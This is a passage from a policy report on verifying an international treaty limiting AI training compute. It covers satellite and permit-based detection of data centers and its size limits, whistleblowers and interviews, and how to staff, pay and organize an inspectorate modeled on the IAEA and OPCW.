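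Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits can add details that the images don't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit usually lists the number and power of the generators. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name.

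Cooling equipment reveals power use because almost all the electricity that a computer consumes turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

power of the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which implied almost exactly the same figure.

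Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, though in practice the results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the available reference values. Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

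To estimate a site's computing power from its electrical power, an analyst also has to know which chips it contains. Satellite images don't show them, so Epoch AI often infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time. The next table shows how much the chip type matters. Its power and computing estimates come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and the survey's list of the largest sites, with each site scaled down to 10 megawatts. The last column uses the same assumptions about chip speed as earlier calculations.

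| Site | Power of the computers, in megawatts | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts | Days for 10 megawatts to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger (China) | 170 | 81,000 | 4,800 | 61 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 8,400 | 34 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 (Memphis) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 11,800 | 24 |
| Google, Omaha, as projected for late 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 22,900 | 13 |

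An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of two or more. The table also shows why a size limit in megawatts would soon be out of date. By 2028, a site too small for satellites to find reliably could do several times as much computing as a site of the same size can now.

The images can also show whether a building is running. Many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves colored traces. In Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, an analyst judged one of Huawei's buildings at Horinger to be operational partly because some cooling fans had left these traces. But images seldom reveal who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 123,000 H100s and says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns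 and uses the chips. The sources listed for the two Chinese sites include no permits or regulatory filings, which are among the most useful documents for studying sites in the United States.

### Reading an image and finding a site

Identifying a substation from above takes practice. The analyst who helped Epoch AI and wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* has years of professional experience and calls image analysis "a complicated art". The equipment is mostly a computer and an account with an image supplier. Recent sharp images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single image can cost several thousand dollars. Individual fans on air-cooled chillers are generally clear only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters.

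The analyst's two case studies show how such images can be used. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, which had permission for 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Once an analyst had identified the turbines, an official without specialist training could have compared the count with the permit.

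In both cases, people already knew where the site was. The Federation of American Scientists report describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, write that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts. The disagreement is partly about budgets. Analysts with a few purchased images have to know where to look, while a government can afford to photograph a whole country repeatedly and have a program sort the images. At $15 per square kilometer, a single set of images of China would cost about $144 million.

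An inspectorate could spend much less by starting with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. These are too coarse to show a cooling fan but frequent enough to reveal newly cleared land and large new buildings. Analysts could then buy sharp images of suspicious sites. This would work better for new construction than for a small data center inside an existing building.

Heat images may also help. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a heat image of a bitcoin mining company's data center in Texas, showing details as small as 3.5 meters. SatVu says the image reveals activity inside the building. Such images could distinguish a running site from an empty building, but bitcoin machines and AI chips both give off heat, so analysts would need other evidence of what was running.

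### How small a site can be

The claim about 10 megawatts rests largely on a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They do not give the total number of sites, so its perfect score on large sites is hard to interpret. If there were 20 large sites, for example, a program that misses 14% of such sites on average would still have a 5% chance of finding them all.

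The four data centers that the program missed drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. This gap matters because about 3,200 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days while drawing only a little over 3 megawatts. A state could therefore exceed a ban at 10^25 FLOP with a site about a third of the size that the program is known to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten also analyzed how well three search methods would work on sites of four sizes. The ratings in this table assume nobody is trying to hide the site, and the last column uses the report's usual speed for an H100.

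| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellite images | Images from aircraft | Electricity records | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Work | Work | Work | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Work | Work | Partly work | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Do not work | Partly work | Partly work | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Do not work | Do not work | Do not work | 8 years |

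The ratings for images depend mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

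Even 100 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. None of the three methods would find them, so enforcing a limit that low depends almost entirely on tracking chips and on people willing to talk.

If a government actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten expect all three methods to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000. They think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide but cannot rule out a hidden site of that size. They warn that very little research exists on concealment and that the 10,000 figure depends on a single study. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence services may have better, secret methods.

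False alarms would limit the search too. Suppose a country has 50,000 buildings large enough to hold 10 megawatts of computers, and ten of them are undeclared data centers. If a program finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, analysts get 510 candidates. If inspectors used the draft treaty's 20 yearly challenge inspections on random candidates, they would have about a one-in-three chance of visiting at least one of the ten hidden sites. Most of the analysts' work would therefore be ruling out false alarms, using permits, older images and business records.

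### What takes a government

Electricity records could eliminate many candidates if the utility provides them. Data centers use a large, steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. An official at a utility could list the customers with this pattern in an afternoon. Some would be refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges or factories that run around the clock. Others would be cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. If the search included data centers as small as 100 kilowatts, the list would be useless, because millions of mid-size businesses use about that much power.

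A foreign verifier would have to trust that the host had not removed anyone from the list. Aircraft also depend on the host, which can close its airspace. Of the three methods in the table, only satellites work without the host's cooperation.

Governments can also use signals intelligence (such as intercepting communications), cyber intelligence (breaking into computers), and human sources, such as a construction manager or a chip dealer. Koopmanschap and Barten thought signals intelligence would probably have the same trouble with small sites as the other methods, but did not estimate how small a site it could find. The size of the building matters less for human sources, though a small site has fewer people to recruit.

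The United States, China and Russia have large intelligence services that do all of this work, and their own reconnaissance satellites. France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan and South Korea also have imaging satellites, and many countries get intelligence from allies. Anyone else can buy images from companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor, or pay for a satellite to photograph a particular place. They can also buy trade data and commercial research on the data center industry, but they can't legally buy access to a utility's customer records or a foreign ministry's messages. A government may also restrict which images its companies sell during a crisis.

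It is unclear how much the intelligence services already know. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to estimate the country's computing power from outside, expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of its own. Such an estimate would help American negotiators but might not convince anyone else. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is hard for third parties to verify because the service that collected it works for one side.

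Secrecy around a data center project is weak evidence of a treaty violation, even in countries with public permits. According to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025), American developers often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, which the industry says keep plans from competitors. Most of the unnamed farmland buyers an analyst might suspect would therefore turn out to be companies such as Amazon and Google.

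### People who know about the site

Reporters have found clusters that satellites might well have missed. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A Blackwell chip is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so these would equal roughly 5,000 H100s. A satellite image could have shown the building, but only people or documents could have revealed that the user was in Shanghai.

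Of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, whistleblower programs and staff interviews are among the most readily available because they need no new or complex technology. Their effectiveness is unclear, since whistleblower programs depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. The scheme uses satellite images and other public information only as supplements.

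A secret training run is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 85 people know, as many as GPT-4's listed core contributors, the chance of at least one report is 57%. With 712, the figure for Gemini, it is 99.9%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, these figures drop to 8% and 51%.

In practice, staff would not decide independently whether to report a violation, because a government would pick people it trusted and could frighten all of them at once. A treaty would have to give staff a safe way to report and protect them and their families afterwards, which is difficult when the violator is their own government. Baker and colleagues also want the reporting programs to be narrow and the reports to stay confidential, so that staff can report a violation without exposing trade secrets.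 Ordinary officials could run the office that receives the reports, with security specialists to protect the reporting channel and an engineer on call to judge technical claims.

Interviews need more technical knowledge. Suppose an engineer says that a team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 2,000 H100s for three weeks. By the formula in the European guidelines, the run would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three months on those chips at 40% utilization. Even if each chip ran at 10^15 FLOP per second without a pause, three weeks would supply only a little more than half of the required FLOP. Either the engineer is wrong or other chips did some of the work. A good interviewer would next ask whether the team used a faster number format, which could explain part of the gap.

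An interviewer therefore has to know how model size, data and chips determine the length of a run, and what normally goes wrong during one. Someone who worked on a real run should remember which hardware kept failing and when the model's errors suddenly jumped. Two colleagues who describe the same failures in different words are more convincing than two who give the same polished account. A police investigator would be better than a machine-learning engineer at noticing evasive answers about travel or pay, so it is probably best for the two to conduct the interview together. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might eventually help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

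Inspectors working inside AI companies could also find signs of undeclared data centers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by placing human inspectors in each other's laboratories. According to the article, most AI companies already record what employees type and see on their screens, and constantly save experiment logs. An inspector might notice a log that names an undeclared cluster. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work, so officials could ask what happened to a team that left together.

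This makes it harder to staff a secret site with people from known companies. But the inspectors would not detect a military program that had its own staff and never used the companies' computers. The AI Frontiers case that inspectors could start without new technology is strong, but a country-wide search would still be needed.

### Dividing up the search

Epoch AI's survey shows that analysts with public data could keep a list of large data centers and measure their growth. An inspectorate could hire people with the same skills. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, reading images takes professional training. The rest of this division of labor is inferred from what each task involves.

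Ordinary officials could collect permits, request utility records, check company registers and compare the results with the declared sites. They could also visit suspicious-looking buildings, as long as a technician went with them to identify the equipment. They would need local language skills more than knowledge of AI.

Intelligence services would be most useful for finding data centers that are smaller than 10 megawatts or deliberately hidden, where public methods are weakest. They would need a few people who understand AI computing, because a case officer who hears about an order for unusual network switches may not realize what it is for. If a service passes on an address but refuses to explain how it got it, the treaty body has to decide whether to use one of its 20 inspections on the tip. An image analyst could at least check whether the building has enough power and cooling for the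 alleged number of chips.

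## Staffing and equipping an inspectorate: nuclear and chemical inspectors as a comparison

Governments already run two large international inspectorates, and their budgets and job notices show what kind of staff an AI treaty might need for work such as following up tips about hidden data centers. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

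The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, is smaller. It planned for 103 inspectors among 471 fixed-term posts in 2025 (OPCW, 2024). It approved 210 inspections of the chemical industry for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

### Who goes into the field

Neither organization relies on customs officers with a few weeks' training. The IAEA requirements in the table come from its 2025 vacancy notices for a *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* and a *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Nuclear Fuel Cycle) (P5)*. The requirements for chemical inspectors come from the OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* vacancy notice for posts starting in August 2026.

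| Post | Education | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspector | Bachelor's degree | 5 years |
| IAEA senior analyst | Master's degree | 10 years |
| OPCW inspector | Advanced degree, or a first degree | 5 years, or 7 with a first degree |
| OPCW munitions specialist without a degree | Certified training, for example in the police or military | 11 years |

IAEA inspectors are trained specialists. The agency accepts degrees in international relations and information analysis as well as physics and engineering, but applicants must have specialized in something relevant to nuclear technology. Much of the inspectors' daily work is simple, such as attaching seals, installing cameras and comparing inventories with the owner's records. According to the IAEA, they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, or about 80 per inspector.

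Inspectorates probably hire specialists to check seals because a small team abroad must also notice when something is wrong with the plant. An AI inspectorate could divide the work more cheaply by sending one engineer with three ordinary officials. That would work for counting servers, but less well for an inspection in which every discrepancy needs an engineer's attention.

The OPCW recruits inspectors in four specialties. Analytical chemists plan and take samples, munitions specialists identify weapons, and health specialists, who must be registered paramedics, look after the team. Chemical production technologists calculate whether the materials entering and leaving a plant balance, much as an auditor would compare a data center's available chip-hours with the declared ones. An AI inspection team might consist of a server technician, a network engineer, an investigator and someone who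 can read training logs. The OPCW accepts 11 years' experience instead of a degree, which would also suit AI inspection because some of the best data-center technicians probably never went to university.

The IAEA says its new inspectors train for months before their first inspections. *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (IAEA Bulletin, 2010) describes a course for 13 recruits that included written and oral tests and ended with an exercise at a working nuclear power plant. A course for AI inspectors could end with an exercise at a working data center where the trainers had swapped a few servers and installed a cable that bypassed a bandwidth limit.

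At the OPCW, 11 new inspectors finished their initial training in the year to July 2025, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Inspectors who may encounter chemical weapons must also practice with toxic chemicals. Later courses cover interviewing, negotiation and the use of a mobile laboratory. AI inspectors could do without breathing apparatus, but would need the training in interviewing and negotiation.

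### What the analysts at headquarters do

The IAEA requires its senior analysts to have twice as much experience as its new inspectors. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the agency reaches a conclusion about a country roughly once a year by comparing the government's reports, inspectors' findings, and information from other sources. An inspector who finds a broken seal supplies one piece of evidence, and colleagues in Vienna help decide what it means.

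Each analyst covers a set of countries. A database searches the internet twice a day for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology, and tags each item by country and facility. The analysts then correct the tags and discard irrelevant items, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated how feasible each counterpart would be. He rated an AI version of the database favorably because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies. Epoch AI's survey of data centers already covers part of this. He gave a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data center because no international body has the power to demand one. These are one researcher's ratings, but they suggest that headquarters work could begin well before anyone has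 the right to enter a building.

Some of the IAEA's experts never carry out inspections. Argonne National Laboratory's *Careers at the IAEA* describes a specialist who measures inspection samples with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that distinguishes atoms by their mass. Member states also lend the agency "cost-free experts", whom the lending government normally pays. For one such post, recruited through an American national laboratory, the IAEA asked for a degree in a field such as engineering, data science or business, and a good knowledge of safeguards.

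Borrowing experts would be riskier for an AI inspectorate. Most people who have managed very large training runs work in the United States or China, the two countries it would inspect most. The IAEA rotates its inspectors among divisions, partly to keep them impartial. An AI body could do the same with its generalists, but it might have only one expert on a given type of chip. Pairing an American expert with a Chinese one would be safer, though the pair might often disagree.

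### How many inspectors

Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors, mentioned earlier, started from the number of chips. An estimate can also start from the number of sites:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × people × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector a year.

This calculation assumes that four people visit each site twice a year for five days, and that each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field. These assumptions do not come from a published plan. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, the agency's head of safeguards told Nuclear Engineering International. Divided among 350 inspectors, that is about 40 days each. The next table therefore gives results for both 100 and 40 field days per inspector.

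| Sites to visit | Number of sites | Inspectors at 100 field days | Inspectors at 40 field days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI sites in Epoch AI's survey, November 2026 | 99 | 40 | 99 |
| All data centers above 10 megawatts, 2023 | 335–1,325 | 134–530 | 335–1,325 |
| All data centers above 0.1 megawatts, 2023 | 10,000–30,000 | 4,000–12,000 | 10,000–30,000 |

At the IAEA's pace, each site would need one full-time inspector. The agency covers 1,300 sites with far fewer than one inspector per site because its average check takes less than five inspector-days, compared with 20 in this estimate.

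Even 20 inspector-days would be enough to open only a small share of the servers at a 10-megawatt site, which has about 1,250 servers with eight H100s each. On the assumptions used earlier for a hall of 100,000 chips, two pairs of inspectors could scan every label and open about 66 servers in five days. If 1% of the servers were false, the inspectors would have a 48% chance of finding at least one in a single visit and a 73% chance over two visits. Visits as short as the IAEA's would leave time for little more than scanning labels.

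The site counts are also uncertain. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim produced the two larger counts in 2023 and were only 70% confident in their range for sites above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Pilz and Heim thought this range was probably too low, because it missed Chinese sites and many data centers that companies run for themselves. But one inspector could probably rule out a bank's data center in an afternoon, and it wouldn't need two visits a year by a team of four.

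Between 40 and 99 inspectors could cover almost half of the world's AI computing capacity by visiting only the sites in Epoch AI's survey. But Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors could not safely ignore the smaller sites, and the last row of the table becomes relevant.

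Inspectors would make up only part of the staff. The OPCW has 24 people handling declarations, 13 in its laboratory, 29 in language services and 44 in confidentiality and security. An AI inspectorate with 134 to 530 inspectors would have a total staff of about 600 to 2,400 if its proportion of inspectors matched the OPCW's. It might need even more people in security because its inspectors would see such valuable information.

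The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million, or about €158,000 for each industry inspection, though the true cost per inspection is lower because the budget also pays for other verification work. At €158,000 per visit, inspecting every site above 10 megawatts twice a year would cost €106 million to €419 million. That is small compared with the $3 billion worth of chips in one hall of 100,000 H100s.

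### Cameras or permanent posts

Two visits a year would not satisfy the draft treaty, which calls for continuous monitoring. If each of Epoch AI's 99 sites had a permanent team of 30, as the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk did, the teams alone would total almost 3,000 people. Cameras and sensors would have to replace many of those people.

International inspectorates have generally used remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Inspectors employed by an international organization used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear tests.

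The finding came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and classifying a few of the 99 mechanisms differently could change the ratio. It also doesn't show that international organizations are better at remote monitoring. They tend to watch many sites for decades, so cameras save them a lot of travel, while two rivals counting missiles may need only a few short visits. An AI treaty would have the same reason to use cameras even if the United States and China inspected each other directly.

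Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, while bilateral treaties relied almost entirely on the parties' own inspectors. Two governments can arrange visits between themselves, but a treaty with 50 members would have 1,225 pairs of countries that might need to do so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

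They also found ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own satellites and sensors, all in bilateral treaties. A similar clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be new, but it would cost nothing and would protect the satellite searches described in the previous section.

### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and estimate that senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW's notice supports the figure for inspectors, giving an estimated $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year, depending on the inspector's location and family. By these estimates, an engineer who left a frontier company to become an inspector at $105,000 a year would give up 79% to 97% of their pay.

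This pay gap matters less for most of the staff. A network engineer or server technician could earn more than $105,000 in California, but that is a good salary in much of the world. The gap is widest for the few people who can judge a training run. Paying 20 of them $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, close to the €23.1 million that the OPCW budgeted for its whole inspections program in 2025. The countries in an AI treaty could easily afford that, but an international organization would struggle to justify paying one employee ten times as much as another.

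The IAEA's grades only partly solve the problem. Senior staff can advance as specialists instead of becoming managers, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, but they remain on the same pay scale. An AI body could hire engineers outside the scale on short contracts, or call on a panel for a few weeks a year. Some engineers might also accept much less money because they believe in the work. A company could lend engineers and keep paying them, but they should not judge that company or its competitors.

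The OPCW limits professional staff to seven years of service, which makes retention harder. According to the OPCW's update, it still has difficulty keeping the right mix of specialties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a brain drain. In November 2024 the member states let the organization rehire former inspectors, which its director-general says has noticeably improved its work.

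A seven-year limit on inspectors' service would do less harm among experts in AI training, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly anyway, than among people who have learned to run an inspection in a hostile country. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an inspector who has to leave in a year may be looking for a job at one of the companies under inspection. A waiting period before joining such a company would help, but it would make recruitment harder still unless the inspectorate paid people during the wait.

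### What countries could share

Most countries have no frontier AI company and could not assemble a full verification team, but they wouldn't need to, because much of the equipment and training is easy to share. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, since joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources.

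A trusted cluster is one thing countries could share. The 96-chip version described earlier would cost about $2.9 million, or about $240,000 each if 12 countries split the cost. They would have to agree on where to put it, and a government might refuse to send confidential records abroad. In that case, the cluster would be used mainly to train inspectors, test the re-execution software and check less sensitive work.

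An AI inspectorate could choose chip laboratories the way the OPCW chooses chemical ones. The OPCW sends samples to a network of designated laboratories and updates the list after each round of proficiency tests. An AI body could send each laboratory a batch of chips, a few with a known alteration, and designate the laboratories that found it. These tests would also give the first reliable measure of how often chip imaging works. Countries without a designated laboratory could ask two in rival countries to examine chips from the same batch.

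Training is already a shared effort in both organizations. The OPCW held its courses with toxic chemicals in Slovakia and Serbia and practiced with its mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. The United Kingdom sponsored a negotiation course for 18 inspectors. The IAEA has run a traineeship since 1983, particularly for young people from countries with little or no nuclear industry. It now lasts ten months, and some trainees go on to work for the agency and others for regulators in their own countries. A similar program in AI verification could place trainees in data centers, which exist in far more countries than nuclear plants do.

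Countries could also keep a joint roster of experts from the trades that builders of test systems are now recruiting from. They would have to vet and agree on the experts beforehand, because a government accused of cheating will object to almost anyone proposed afterward. Getting the experts to the site quickly also takes preparation. In May 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, 51 of its 193 members still had not named the airports or border crossings where inspectors could enter. Another 29 issued visas for a year or less, although the convention requires two years.

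Judgment is the hardest thing for countries to share. Suppose the inspectorate reports a million unexplained chip-hours at an American data center. American engineers attribute them to an inefficient training run, but Chinese engineers disagree. A country such as Brazil or Kenya would have to decide which side to believe. It would need someone who could ask how each side had estimated the chips' utilization and whether similar clusters had done better, but it would not need its own cluster or microscopes.

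Judging by the questions involved, three to five people might be enough for this: one or two who have trained models at a university or a smaller company, a hardware engineer, and someone who knows the treaty. They could find out whether the two sides disagree about the evidence or only about an assumption, and tell their government how much depends on it, though they could not settle a dispute between the world's best engineers. A government without this advice would probably vote with its closest ally. Neighboring countries could share a team if their governments trusted one another.

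### A new body or an existing one

Giving the job to the IAEA would save time. It has training courses, field equipment, regional offices and decades of experience with seals and cameras. But its staff specialize in nuclear technology, and its inspectors are already busy. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints. On the larger estimate for sites above 10 megawatts, the IAEA would have to more than double its number of inspectors.

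Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization modeled on the OPCW, especially in how it deals with industry, with a permanent monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests. The network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and inspectors would follow up anomalies. The researchers also point out that the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. A new treaty could let the organization's technical staff revise its procedures without every government having to ratify the changes.

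A new inspectorate would face the same problems as existing ones. In November 2025, 32 OPCW members were behind on their contributions, and members say late payments harm the organisation's operations. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. This makes the proposal to have anomalies automatically trigger inspections more attractive, but the inspectorate would need enough skilled analysts to avoid sending a team every time a meter malfunctions.

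The case for a new body is stronger overall, mainly because it could set its own pay and hire the people it needs. It could still borrow much from the existing inspectorates. The OPCW has 103 inspectors and limits their service to seven years, so it loses at least 15 a year on average unless it rehires them. Those who leave know how to plan a visit, preserve evidence and deal with an uncooperative host, and they could learn to recognize a server much faster than they learned those skills. In its first two years, an AI inspectorate might depend more on such people than on AI experts.

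Governments could prepare without deciding on any institution. In 2026, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It sets out what the United States should do before AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI. The recommendations cover seven areas, including the government's ability to understand and respond to this research, and faster development of verification technology for countries that distrust each other.

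Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they favor measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear. Tests of chip laboratories and research on network taps easily meet that standard, but hiring hundreds of inspectors before a treaty exists would not. They also warn against new regulatory bodies that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. An inspectorate that depended on engineers on loan from two or three AI companies would be open to that objection.

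Work under domestic law could give inspectors their first training. Fist and colleagues call on Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026 that would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would have to read those reports, question the companies' engineers and decide which explanations to believe. BIS, also part of the department, already plans to hire engineers for its export cases. After a few years, officials with that experience would be obvious candidates for an American team under a treaty.
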